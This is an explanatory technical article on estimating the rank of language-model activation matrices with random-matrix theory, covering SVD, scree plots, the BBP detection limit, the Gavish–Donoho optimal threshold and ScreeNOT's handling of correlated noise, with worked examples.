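# Random-matrix thresholds for estimating the rank of neural activations: ScreeNOT and related methods

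## What is the rank of an activation matrix, and why must it be estimated?

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, at least one per layer. The numbers in these vectors are the network's activations, and in a large language model each vector has thousands of them. They do not all vary independently. For example, two neurons that always rise and fall together count as one direction. Researchers often want to know how many independent directions a layer uses, which in linear algebra is called the rank. The rank can be computed exactly, but the result is nearly the same for every layer, so researchers have to estimate the count they want.

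One family of rank estimates uses random-matrix theory to predict how strong a direction made only of noise can look, and counts any stronger direction as signal. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) derives such a cutoff for noise whose entries may be correlated in ways the user does not know.

To build an activation matrix, a researcher picks a place in a neural network, runs $n$ inputs through the network, records the vector at that place for each input, and stacks the vectors as the rows of an $n \times p$ matrix $Y$. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a common place to record is the residual stream, where each token has a vector to which every layer adds its output. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) uses one row for every token in a set of prompts; for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from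 Meta, each row has 4,096 entries. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses one row for each sentence, the vector at its last token.

The rank of an activation matrix depends on the inputs as well as the layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that, by their summary measure, the residual stream in the middle layer of the model Qwen3-8B had a dimension of 3,140 for Chinese text and 2,000 for code from GitHub. They recorded 10 million vectors for each kind of activation and excluded the rare vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, since a few outliers can inflate the variance along some directions.

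### Exact rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows such that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. (Counting columns gives the same number.) Take three inputs and two neurons:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\\3&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of $(1,2)$, so $A$ has rank 1. The second neuron is always twice as active as the first, so a single number per input describes both.

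The singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds this sort of structure in any matrix. It writes $Y$ as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$Y=\sum_i y_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector with one entry per column, so it is a direction in activation space. Each $u_i$ is a unit vector with one entry per row, and its entries show how much of that direction each input has. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The singular value $y_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th piece. The singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, and the rank is the number of them above zero. $A$ has only one nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{70}\approx 8.37$, and its direction is $(1,2)/\sqrt5$.

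Changing the last entry of $A$ from 6 to 6.1 makes the singular values 8.44 and 0.026. The rank rises from 1 to 2, although the new direction is more than 300 times weaker than the old one. Any change to a single entry of $A$ would raise the rank, because a matrix of this shape has rank 1 only if every pair of rows satisfies an exact equality, such as $1\times 6-2\times 3=0$, and the change breaks at least one of these equalities. Likewise, if a larger matrix has $n$ at least $p$ and independent, continuous random noise is added to every entry, its rank is $p$ with probability one.

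Real activations look like the disturbed matrix. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that every singular value exceeded 1 percent of the largest, both in the residual stream and in the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token by itself. The output of attention, the part that moves information between tokens, was the most concentrated of the three, but 74.7 percent of its singular values still exceeded that threshold, and the rest were small but not necessarily zero. Exact rank drops only when something forces it to, such as having fewer inputs than neurons. The output of a single attention head also has limited rank. It passes through a vector of $d/H$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model and $H$ is the number of heads, so its rank is at most $d/H$.

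A full-rank matrix can also have directions that don't matter. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) describes linear maps, built from the attention weights of Llama-2-7b, that are full-rank by their singular values. Keeping only their strongest directions did not reduce performance on the tasks they were used for.

Before taking the SVD, researchers usually centre the matrix by subtracting the average row $\mu$ from every row. The average row of $A$ is $(2,4)$, and subtracting it leaves $(-1,-2)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$. The rank is still 1, but the singular value has fallen from $\sqrt{70}$ to $\sqrt{10}$, so the mean accounted for six-sevenths of the original squared singular value. In general, the mean adds a rank-one term with singular value $\sqrt n\,\lVert\mu\rVert$, which grows with the number of inputs $n$ and can be much larger than everything else in the matrix.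 The SVD of the centred matrix is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), and $y_i^2/n$ is the variance of the activations along $v_i$.

### What researchers use the number for

Some researchers estimate rank to decide how many directions to edit, where an error can affect more than the intended behavior. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He et al., 2024) presents a method for making language models less toxic by changing their weights. The researchers ran pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, subtracted one set of vectors from the other, projected out the mean direction (which corresponded to stop words and other frequent tokens), and took the SVD of the remainder. In GPT-2, with 500 samples, the top two singular vectors matched swear words, while the third and fourth matched general topics such as news and politics. The method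 removes the top $k$ directions from the weights, so this result suggests that setting $k = 4$ would also remove directions related to ordinary topics.

The rank estimate can be less exact when the components are inspected afterward. *Steering the Language Axis* keeps the top 150 components and then searches them for the one that best separates two languages, so the count only has to be large enough to include that component.

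Other researchers want to know the dimension of the subspace that holds a concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define such a subspace as the span of a set of basis vectors and show that it may not be unique. They compared two ways of finding a subspace for gender in the text model BERT. A classifier could recover gender from either subspace as well as from the full vector, but one method left a lot of gender information outside its subspace and the other left almost none. A concept may therefore not have a single well-defined dimension, even without noise. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) finds a task subspace of 60 to 70 dimensions under a 98 percent criterion, stable across a range of prompt setups, but notes that this does not imply one exact "true" rank.

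Counting dimensions can also test a theory. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on artificial sequences from five hidden processes. A network's activations should vary in 10 dimensions if it tracked the processes separately and in 242 if it tracked them jointly. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance, close to the prediction for separate tracking. The two predictions are so far apart that the choice of cutoff hardly affects this conclusion, but it does affect the count. At 95 percent of variance, the joint arrangement would have needed only 135 dimensions.

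Rank also matters for compressing activations and comparing parts of a network. Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest components of an activation and measured how well the model still predicted text. For attention outputs, 39.1 percent of the dimensions recovered more than 99 percent of the performance that the model lost when they set the activation to zero. The same recovery required 95.3 percent of the dimensions for MLP outputs and 96.9 percent for the residual stream.

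These uses can require different numbers of dimensions. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) predicts recordings of brain activity from language model activations. When the method chose dimensions for their predictive value, tens were enough (20 on average in one dataset). PCA, which ranks directions by variance, generally needed hundreds to predict as well.

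### The scree plot

A popular way to choose a cutoff is to use a scree plot, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in 1966. It shows a dataset's eigenvalues in decreasing order. For a centred matrix, these are the squares of the singular values, up to a constant factor. The curve often drops steeply and then levels off, and Cattell's rule keeps the components before the bend, or elbow. The flat part resembles scree, the loose rubble at the foot of a cliff, which gives the plot its name.

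Raters often agree poorly when they read scree plots. Streiner (1998), in *Factors Affecting Reliability of Interpretations of Scree Plots*, gave ten plots to six experienced raters and eleven novices. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters give the same answer for each plot and about 0 when their answers are unrelated to the plot. The correlation was 0.33 for both groups on five plots of artificial data, but only 0.05 for one group and 0.00 for the other on five plots of real data. The novices were, if anything, slightly more consistent than the experienced raters. Streiner attributed the poor agreement to error in the data and to differences in the proportions of the graphs' axes.

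The position of the elbow depends on how the singular values are plotted. For example, suppose the values fall off as $1/i$ and the elbow is the point where the curve slopes at 45 degrees in a square frame. The elbow is then at $\sqrt{100}=10$ if the first 100 values are plotted, and at 64 if the first 4,096 are. Plotting the squares of the first 100 values, as Cattell would have done, moves it to about 6. On logarithmic axes, the same values form a straight line, which has no elbow.

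In a 1977 trial, Cattell and Vogelmann found that the scree test beat the Kaiser–Guttman rule, which keeps every eigenvalue above 1, and that it located the correct number of factors within narrow limits. Raîche, Walls and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Graphical Solutions for Cattell's Scree Test*, cite later work in which the test seldom kept more than two components too many. They also tried replacing visual judgment with formulas. Their "acceleration factor" picks the sharpest bend, where $\lambda_{i+1}-2\lambda_i+\lambda_{i-1}$ is largest and $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue. Their "optimal coordinate" extends a straight line back from the tail and keeps the eigenvalues on or above it. On simulated data with 36 or 72 variables and three or six major components, the acceleration factor gave the right count in 17 to 50 percent of trials, depending on the design, and the optimal coordinate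 in 20 to 82 percent. Using a formula removes the disagreement between readers, but it does not explain why a bend should mark the end of the signal.

### Signal plus noise

Such an explanation needs some account of what the small singular values are. The usual one is the signal-plus-noise model, which treats the recorded matrix as the sum of a hidden matrix with few independent directions and a matrix of random noise that has nothing to do with it:

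$$Y=X+Z$$

Here $X$ has low rank $r$, $Z$ is random and independent of $X$, and the researcher observes only $Y$ but wants to know $r$. Since $Z$ makes $Y$ full-rank, the researcher has to estimate $r$ from the sizes of $Y$'s singular values, in particular from which ones are too large to come from noise alone.

Uppaal and colleagues write their matrix of toxic-minus-non-toxic vectors in exactly this form. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a closely related model to language-model activations and uses the range of eigenvalues that pure noise would produce as its reference for what is noise-like. Both papers make a modelling choice. Nobody adds $Z$ to a network, and whether any part of a layer's activations behaves like independent noise is an empirical question.

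The model also makes it possible to score a cutoff. Keep the pieces of the SVD whose singular values exceed a threshold $\theta$, drop the others, and call the result $\hat X_\theta$. The squared-error loss is the sum of the squared differences between this reconstruction and the true signal:

$$\lVert \hat X_\theta - X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\hat X_{\theta,ij}-X_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

In the small example, let $A$ be the signal and the extra 0.1 the noise. Keeping nothing gives a loss of 70. Keeping both pieces reproduces the disturbed matrix exactly, including the noise, and gives a loss of 0.0100. The second piece exists only because of the noise, so keeping only the first lowers the loss slightly, to 0.0093.

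The cutoff with the lowest loss does not always keep $r$ pieces. Donoho and colleagues built a 500-by-500 matrix from a signal of rank 4, with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and added mildly correlated noise. An exhaustive search showed that the best reconstruction kept only three pieces. The fourth direction was part of the signal, but it was so weak relative to the noise that keeping its estimate would have raised the loss.

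## When can a signal be seen above noise, and where should the cutoff sit?

Setting a cutoff requires knowing which singular values noise produces by itself. The answer is simplest for white noise, where the entries of $Z$ are independent with mean zero and equal variance. Gavish and Donoho (2013) found the cutoff that minimizes squared-error loss for large matrices with this kind of noise in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*.

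The formulas are simplest when each noise entry has variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. The aspect ratio is $\gamma=p/n$, where $p$ is the number of columns. A matrix with more columns than rows is transposed first, so $\gamma$ is at most 1. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per entry, dividing the matrix by $\sigma\sqrt n$ puts it on this scale.

Suppose the signal varies across inputs with standard deviation $s$ along some direction in activation space. Its singular value is $\sqrt n\,s$, and dividing by $\sigma\sqrt n$ gives the signal strength $x=s/\sigma$. White noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ along every direction, so $x^2$ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance along the signal's direction.

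### The singular values of noise alone

The squared singular values of $Z$ add up to the sum of its squared entries, which is about $np\times\frac1n=p$. There are $p$ singular values, so their average square is about 1. When $n$ is much larger than $p$, they are all close to 1, because the noise is equally strong in every direction and there are enough inputs to estimate its strength accurately. With fewer inputs per neuron, chance makes some directions look stronger than others.

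The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, describes the spread. As $n$ and $p$ grow with $\gamma$ fixed, the singular values $z$ of the noise settle into the density

$$f(z)=\frac{\sqrt{4\gamma-(z^2-1-\gamma)^2}}{\pi\gamma z},\qquad 1-\sqrt\gamma\le z\le 1+\sqrt\gamma.$$

This continuous band is the noise bulk, and its top, $1+\sqrt\gamma$, is the bulk edge. For a square matrix, the density is a quarter circle from 0 to 2. For 4,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5. PCA on a pure-noise matrix of that size would find nine times as much variance along the strongest direction as along the weakest, even though the noise has no preferred direction.

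The two edges come from a quadratic equation. Let $G(t)$ be the average of $1/(t-z_i^2)$ over the $p$ singular values, a function that determines the density. The cavity method, which Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, uses to derive most of the field's classic results, takes one piece out of a random matrix and works out how it interacts with the rest. Here the piece is a column of $Z$. The column is random and independent of the others, so its effect depends only on averages over the remaining singular values, and in a large matrix those averages are the same with or without it. This gives

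$$G=\frac{1}{t-(1-\gamma)-\gamma t\,G}.$$

The solution for $G$ contains the square root of $(t-1-\gamma)^2-4\gamma$. The density is nonzero only where this root is imaginary, which happens when $t$ lies between $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. Since $t$ stands for a squared singular value, the edges of the bulk are $1-\sqrt\gamma$ and $1+\sqrt\gamma$.

The noise entries don't have to be Gaussian. If their distribution has a finite fourth moment (which rules out very heavy tails), the largest noise singular value converges to the bulk edge as the matrix grows. In a finite matrix, it still fluctuates by an amount that shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$, which is a few thousandths for the 4,000-by-1,000 matrix.

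### The detection limit

Now add a signal of fixed rank. A few signal directions do not change the bulk, but a strong enough one adds a singular value above it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved where this value lands. For a signal direction of strength $x$, the observed value $y$ solves

$$D(y)=\frac{1}{x^2},$$

where $D(y)$ is the product of two averages of $y/(y^2-z_i^2)$ over the noise singular values. One average runs over the $p$ singular values. The other runs over the same values padded with $n-p$ zeros, since the input side of the matrix has $n$ dimensions. $D$ is large when $y$ is close to the noise values and small when $y$ is far above them.

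For white noise, $D$ falls from $1/\sqrt\gamma$ at the bulk edge towards 0 as $y$ grows. The equation therefore has a solution above the edge only if $1/x^2$ is less than $1/\sqrt\gamma$, or

$$x>\gamma^{1/4}.$$

The detection limit is the signal strength below which a lone signal leaves the largest singular value at the bulk edge, where it would be if there were no signal.

Researchers call the change at this limit the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who studied it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). They considered samples whose true covariance matrix has eigenvalue 1 in all but a few directions. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance separates from the rest only if a true eigenvalue exceeds $1+\sqrt\gamma$. A signal of strength $x$ adds variance $x^2$ to a noise variance of 1, so their condition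 is $1+x^2>1+\sqrt\gamma$, which is the same limit. They proved this for complex Gaussian data and conjectured that real data has the same critical value. The theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi covers both.

A detectable signal can be a tiny part of the matrix. With 4,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the detection limit is 0.707. A signal of that strength has a squared size of 0.5, while the squared noise entries add up to about 1,000. The noise is 2,000 times larger in total, but it is spread over 1,000 directions, while the signal occupies one. Collecting more inputs lowers the limit slowly, by the fourth root of the increase, so halving it takes sixteen times as many inputs.

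The limit also assumes that the rank is negligible next to the size of the matrix. In *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025) analyze the case where the rank is a fixed fraction of the shorter side and all the signals are equally strong. The signals then change the shape of the bulk and must be stronger to form a separate band above it. The extra squared strength they need grows as the cube root of the rank fraction, so it rises steeply near zero. At $\gamma=0.25$, their leading-order formula raises the limit from 0.71 to about 0.84 when the rank is 1 percent of the number of columns.

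### How noise moves and tilts a signal

For white noise, the equation for $y$ has an explicit solution:

$$y^2=x^2+1+\gamma+\frac{\gamma}{x^2}.$$

The observed singular value is always larger than the true one. When the signal is strong, most of the increase comes from two noise contributions. Write the signal as $x\,a b^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors over inputs and neurons. Multiplying $Y$ by $b$ gives $xa+Zb$, and $Zb$ has $n$ random entries of variance $1/n$, which add about 1 to the squared length. Multiplying $Y^\top$ by $a$ adds $p$ random entries of variance $1/n$, which contribute about $\gamma$. The remaining term in $y^2$, $\gamma/x^2$, matters only for weak signals. At the detection limit, the four terms add up to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, so the observed value is exactly at the edge of the bulk. For a square matrix, the formula simplifies to $y=x+1/x$.

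Noise also rotates the singular vectors. Let $u$ and $v$ be the observed vectors over inputs and neurons. Above the detection limit, their squared cosines with the true ones approach

$$\langle v,b\rangle^2=\frac{x^4-\gamma}{x^4+\gamma x^2},\qquad \langle u,a\rangle^2=\frac{x^4-\gamma}{x^4+x^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.25$ and $x=2$, the squared cosine is 0.93 for the neuron vector and 0.79 for the input vector, where 1 means perfect agreement. The neuron vector, which gives the direction in activation space, is more accurate because each of its 1,000 entries is estimated from 4,000 inputs, while each input's score is estimated from only 1,000 neurons.

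Both cosines fall to zero as $x$ approaches the detection limit, so a signal just above the limit produces a visible singular value whose singular vectors carry almost no information about the signal's direction. This gradual decline depends on the shape of the noise bulk near its edge, where the Marchenko–Pastur density falls to zero like a square root. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) considers a symmetric random matrix with one added signal. The overlap also vanishes smoothly in that model if the edge is blunt enough, but it jumps from zero to a positive value if the density near the edge falls to zero faster than linearly.

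### The threshold with the lowest loss

A hard threshold keeps every singular value above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. To find the best one, take a single signal direction and suppose that the reconstruction includes the observed piece $uv^\top$ with some weight $w$. Its squared-error loss is

$$\lVert w\,uv^\top-x\,ab^\top\rVert_F^2=w^2+x^2-2wxC,$$

where $C=\langle u,a\rangle\langle v,b\rangle$ is the product of the two cosines. (With several signals of different strengths, the losses simply add up, because in the limit the observed vectors of one signal have no overlap with the true vectors of another.)

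As a function of $w$, this is a parabola with its lowest point at $w=xC$. A hard threshold can't use that weight. It allows only $w=y$, which keeps the direction, or $w=0$, which drops it. The parabola is symmetric, so keeping is better exactly when $y$ is closer to $xC$ than 0 is:

$$y<2xC.$$

For a square matrix, $C=1-1/x^2$ and $y=x+1/x$. The condition becomes

$$x+\frac1x<2x-\frac2x,$$

which simplifies to $x^2>3$. A signal with $x=\sqrt3$ appears at $y=\sqrt3+1/\sqrt3=4/\sqrt3\approx2.309$, and this is the optimal threshold. The researcher can't see $x$, but $y$ increases with $x$, so a cutoff on $y$ does the same job.

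The same steps work for other shapes. Substituting the formulas for $y$ and $C$ gives a loss of $1+\gamma+3\gamma/x^2$ if the direction is kept and $x^2$ if it is dropped. The two are equal when $x^4-(1+\gamma)x^2-3\gamma=0$. Solving for $x^2$ and converting to the observed scale gives

$$\lambda_*(\gamma)=\sqrt{2(\gamma+1)+\frac{8\gamma}{(\gamma+1)+\sqrt{\gamma^2+14\gamma+1}}}.$$

The threshold is 1.58 at $\gamma=0.1$, 1.76 at 0.25, 1.98 at 0.5 and 2.31 at 1. In the original units it is $\lambda_*(\gamma)\,\sigma\sqrt n$. For example, a 4,000-by-1,000 matrix with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 has a bulk edge at 9.5 and a threshold at 11.1. Gavish and Donoho note that Patrick Perry's earlier doctoral thesis proposed an equivalent threshold.

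### An example with six directions

Consider a matrix with $n=4{,}000$ and $p=1{,}000$, so $\gamma=0.25$. The signal has rank 6, with strengths 10, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.9 and 0.6. The bulk edge is 1.5, the detection limit is 0.707 and the threshold is 1.758. The formulas give these large-matrix values:

| True strength $x$ | Observed value $y$ | Squared cosine of neuron vector | Loss if kept | Loss if dropped | Above 1.758? |
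|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.06 | 0.997 | 1.26 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 | 1.44 | 4 | yes |
| 1.5 | 1.90 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 2.25 | yes |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 | no |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 0.81 | no |
| 0.6 | 1.50 (bulk edge) | 0 | 2.61 | 0.36 | no |

The true rank is 6. In the large-matrix limit, five of the six directions are detectable. The sixth has a signal strength below the detection limit of 0.707, so it can't be separated from the bulk of noise singular values. The threshold keeps three of the five detectable directions.

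Keeping three directions gives a total loss of 6.45, and keeping all five visible ones raises it to 8.81. A researcher who knew that the true rank was 6 and therefore kept six directions would have a loss of 11.06.

The fourth direction is real and visible. Its neuron vector has a squared cosine of 0.60 with the true one, compared with an average of 0.001 for a random direction, so there is good reason to look at it if the goal is only to find where the signal lies. The threshold drops it because its ideal weight, $xC$, is 0.47, and adding it at its observed strength of 1.58 would add more error than signal.

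More data would not change the number of directions kept. If the researcher collected 64,000 inputs from the same source, the detection limit would fall to 0.354, and all six directions would be detectable. But a direction would still need a strength of about 1.03 to be worth keeping, so the threshold would again keep three. In the limit of unlimited inputs, the requirement is $x>1$, so the signal variance along a direction must exceed the noise variance. Extra inputs make the neuron vector more accurate, but each one also has its own noisy score.

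### Why cutting at the bulk edge loses

The bulk edge looks like the natural cutoff, because noise alone could have produced any singular value below it. People who use a scree plot also cut roughly there, at the elbow. Gavish and Donoho point out that the elbow is at the bulk edge when the noise is white and the rank is low.

When a signal is just above the bulk edge, its observed singular vectors are tilted so far from the true ones that the component is mostly noise. In a square matrix, a signal barely stronger than $x=1$ has an observed value barely above 2. Dropping it adds about 1 to the squared error, while keeping it adds about 5. The optimal threshold is therefore higher than the bulk edge, by 15 to 20 percent for $\gamma$ above 0.2 and by about 40 percent as $\gamma$ approaches zero. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which applies the optimal threshold to changes in a model's weights,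 also treats the edge as a principled boundary that doesn't determine how to remove the noise.

The gap exists only because a hard threshold either keeps a direction whole or drops it. A method that could give each direction its ideal weight $xC$ would use every direction above the bulk edge, since $C$ is positive as soon as a signal is detectable. For a square matrix this weight is $\sqrt{y^2-4}$, which is zero at the edge and rises smoothly. In the six-direction example, ideal weights would keep five directions and lower the loss from 6.45 to 5.15. So the best hard threshold and the best shrinkage rule keep different numbers of directions for the same matrix and noise model.

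Gavish and Donoho compared several rules by their worst-case loss over all possible signal strengths, for a square matrix with a signal of rank $r$:

| Rule | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Best possible shrinkage of singular values | $2r$ |
| Hard threshold at $4/\sqrt3$ | $3r$ |
| Hard threshold at 2.02 | about $4.26r$ |
| Keeping exactly $r$ pieces, with $r$ known | $5r$ |
| Best soft threshold | $6r$ |

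Any hard threshold does worst on a signal whose observed singular values all land exactly on the cutoff. A ranking of methods by worst-case loss may not hold for every signal. For example, soft thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value, does worst on strong signals, but near $x=\sqrt3$ its loss is about $2.38r$, compared with $3r$ for the optimal hard threshold.

In the large-matrix limit, no other fixed threshold above the bulk edge has a lower loss than $\lambda_*(\gamma)$, and neither does keeping exactly $r$ pieces. This holds for every combination of signal strengths, not just the worst case, and a researcher doesn't need to know the rank to use $\lambda_*(\gamma)$.

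Sourav Chatterjee proposed the threshold of 2.02 as a reasonable choice for a much wider range of problems. It doesn't depend on the matrix's shape, so it is too low for square matrices and too high for long ones. In the six-direction example, it would keep only two directions, giving a loss of 7.12.

Donoho and colleagues later strengthened the result from an average over large problems to individual matrices. As the matrix grows, the probability approaches 1 that this threshold gives the lowest loss of any hard threshold for that particular matrix, even one chosen with knowledge of the true signal. The exception is when a signal's observed value lands exactly on the threshold.

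### How well the limit describes real sizes

All these results assume that the matrix dimensions grow without bound while the rank and signal strengths stay fixed. They also assume either noise whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, such as Gaussian noise, or random signal directions. If neither condition holds, the loss can depend on which neurons carry the signal as well as on its strength.

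Gavish and Donoho tested the asymptotic formulas on simulated small square matrices with four kinds of white noise: Gaussian, uniform, random signs, and a heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution. They averaged the loss over 50 noise draws for each signal and found the formulas a useful guide even at these sizes. For weak and moderate signals, the optimal threshold reduced the loss by 30 to 80 percent.

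The formulas were inaccurate when the rank was not small relative to the matrix, such as 4 in a 50-by-50 matrix, because the signals interact. They were also inaccurate when the threshold was very close to the bulk edge, because some noise values exceed it by chance. This second problem hardly affects the optimal threshold, which is well above the edge.

Random fluctuation can hide a signal even when it is above the detection limit. An observed signal value well above the edge fluctuates by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. In the six-direction example, this is about 0.01 for the fifth value, 1.54, so that value would usually be distinct from the bulk. But a signal of strength 0.75, also above the detection limit, would appear at 1.502. The largest noise value varies by more than this signal's distance from the edge, so nobody could reliably tell the two apart. The number of retained values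 is less sensitive to fluctuation, because the third and fourth values, 1.90 and 1.58, are both far from the threshold of 1.758.

*Smooth Hard-Thresholding for Singular Values with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate* (2026) chooses a threshold without relying on the large-matrix limit. Stein's method estimates the expected loss of a reconstruction without access to the true signal, but it does not apply to a rule with a sudden jump. The paper replaces the jump with a steep S-shaped curve, which gives an exactly unbiased estimate for Gaussian noise and any threshold fixed in advance. The user then picks the candidate threshold with the lowest estimate, but that estimate is no longer unbiased because the user selected it for being low.

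### When the noise level is unknown

The threshold $\lambda_*(\gamma)\,\sigma\sqrt n$ requires the noise level $\sigma$, which nobody knows for a real activation matrix. Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value. If the rank is small, nearly all the singular values belong to the noise bulk, and a handful of signals can shift the median by only a few places in the ordering, however strong they are. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the median that noise of a known level would have, so comparing it with the observed median reveals the level:

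$$\hat\sigma=\frac{y_{\text{med}}}{\sqrt{n\,\mu_\gamma}}.$$

Here $y_{\text{med}}$ is the median of the observed singular values, and $\mu_\gamma$ is the median of the squared singular values under the law. $\mu_\gamma$ has no closed formula but is easy to compute numerically. For a square matrix it is about 0.653.

Putting $\hat\sigma$ into the threshold cancels the factor $\sqrt n$ and leaves a constant times the median:

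$$\hat\tau=\omega(\gamma)\,y_{\text{med}},\qquad \omega(\gamma)=\frac{\lambda_*(\gamma)}{\sqrt{\mu_\gamma}}.$$

For a square matrix the constant is $2.309/\sqrt{0.653}\approx2.858$, so the rule keeps every singular value more than 2.858 times the median singular value. For $\gamma=0.25$ the constant is 1.837. In the six-direction example the median would be about 0.957, which again gives a threshold of 1.758. The approximation $\omega(\gamma)\approx0.56\gamma^3-0.95\gamma^2+1.82\gamma+1.43$ is accurate to within 0.02. As the matrix grows, the estimated threshold converges to the one for known noise, and all the guarantees still hold.

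The rule is easy to use because it needs only the singular values and the shape of the matrix. But it estimates the upper edge of the noise bulk from the median singular value, using a ratio that is known only because the noise is assumed to be white. Correlated noise can push that edge much further above the median, and some noise singular values may then exceed a cutoff set at a fixed multiple of the median and be counted as signal.

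## How does ScreeNOT set the cutoff when the noise is correlated and unknown?

The shape of the bulk depends on how the noise is correlated, which users rarely know. ScreeNOT therefore estimates the shape from the observed singular values. It needs one other input, an upper bound $k$ on the signal's rank.

### How correlation changes the noise bulk

Suppose two neurons each have noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The noise has variance 1.5 along the direction in which the neurons move together and 0.5 along the direction in which they move oppositely. The correlation makes the noise stronger in one direction than the other without changing either neuron's variance.

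Correlated noise can make the white-noise rule fail badly in a large matrix. One example is a matrix with 100,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and no signal. The neurons form 200 groups of five, with a noise correlation of 0.5 within each group and zero between groups. Each group then has one direction with noise variance 3 and four with variance 0.5. White noise in a matrix of this shape would have singular values between 0.9 and 1.1, but the correlated noise has 800 singular values near 0.7 and 200 near 1.7. The median is about 0.72, so the white-noise rule puts its cutoff at about 1.03 and keeps 200 directions of pure noise. The true bulk edge is 1.81, and the threshold with the lowest loss is 2.10.

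Correlation between inputs also widens the bulk, because neighbouring tokens with similar noise provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated tokens. In one example from Donoho and colleagues, each noise entry in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is 0.4 times the entry above it plus fresh noise, scaled to keep the variance the same. In the large-matrix limit, this moves the bulk edge from 2 to 2.29 and the optimal threshold from 2.31 to 2.53, so the white-noise threshold would be just above the new edge.

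Donoho and colleagues also simulated large noise matrices of several kinds and estimated the edge and optimal threshold for each. These are their values for $\gamma=0.5$, next to the threshold that the white-noise formula gives if the user knows the total noise variance:

| Noise | Bulk edge | White-noise threshold | Optimal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.70 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Variance 1 along half the directions, 10 along the rest | 4.76 | 4.64 | 5.34 |
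| Variances spread evenly from 1 to 10 | 4.40 | 4.64 | 4.96 |
| Every noise singular value exactly 1 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 1.62 |

In the second row, the white-noise threshold is inside the bulk, so some noise would count as signal. In the third row, it is above the bulk's edge but still too low. In the last row, an artificial case where the bulk has no width, it is too high and would discard useful signals.

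Correlated noise also occurs in medical recordings. In *Data-Driven Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values Under High-Dimensional Noise*, Su and Wu (2022) separate a fetus's heartbeat from its mother's in a single recording from the mother's abdomen. They treat the mother's heartbeat as the low-rank signal and everything else, including the fetus's heartbeat, as noise. This noise is correlated both within and between segments of the recording, and a method that assumes white noise recovered some segments poorly. They add that common filters can make white noise correlated.

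### The six assumptions

Donoho and colleagues prove their results for a sequence of growing matrices $Y=X+Z$ under six assumptions:

1. The number of inputs $n$ and the number of neurons $p$ grow together, and $p/n$ approaches a fixed aspect ratio $\gamma$.
2. The signal's rank and singular values stay fixed as the matrix grows, and no two of its nonzero singular values are equal.
3. The signal's singular vectors point in random directions. (Alternatively, they can point anywhere if rotating the noise matrix on either side leaves its distribution unchanged.)
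4. The noise is independent of the signal, and its singular values settle into a fixed distribution with a finite upper edge.
5. The largest noise singular value converges to that edge, so no noise value strays above the bulk.
6. The bulk has enough mass near its edge. Formally, the average of $1/(y-z)^2$ over the noise singular values $z$ grows without limit as $y$ comes down to the edge.

The fourth assumption limits the singular values, not the matrix entries. Gaussian entries are unbounded, but the singular values of a large Gaussian matrix still form a bulk with a sharp edge.

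The fifth rules out noise that is unusually strong along only a few directions. In the groups-of-five example, the strong noise directions make up 20% of all directions, so they are part of the bulk. If there were only three of them, they would stand above the bulk and look exactly like signals.

The sixth assumption holds if the density of the bulk falls to zero at its edge no faster than linearly. It ensures that a signal just above the detection limit produces singular vectors in the data that carry almost no information about the signal, as with white noise.

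A broad family of noise meets assumptions 4 to 6. The noise can have any fixed pattern of correlation between neurons, as long as it is independent from one input to the next, its variances along different directions converge to a limiting distribution with no outliers, and the random entries used to generate it have a finite fourth moment. For these matrices, the density falls to zero like a square root near the edge, as the Marchenko–Pastur density does.

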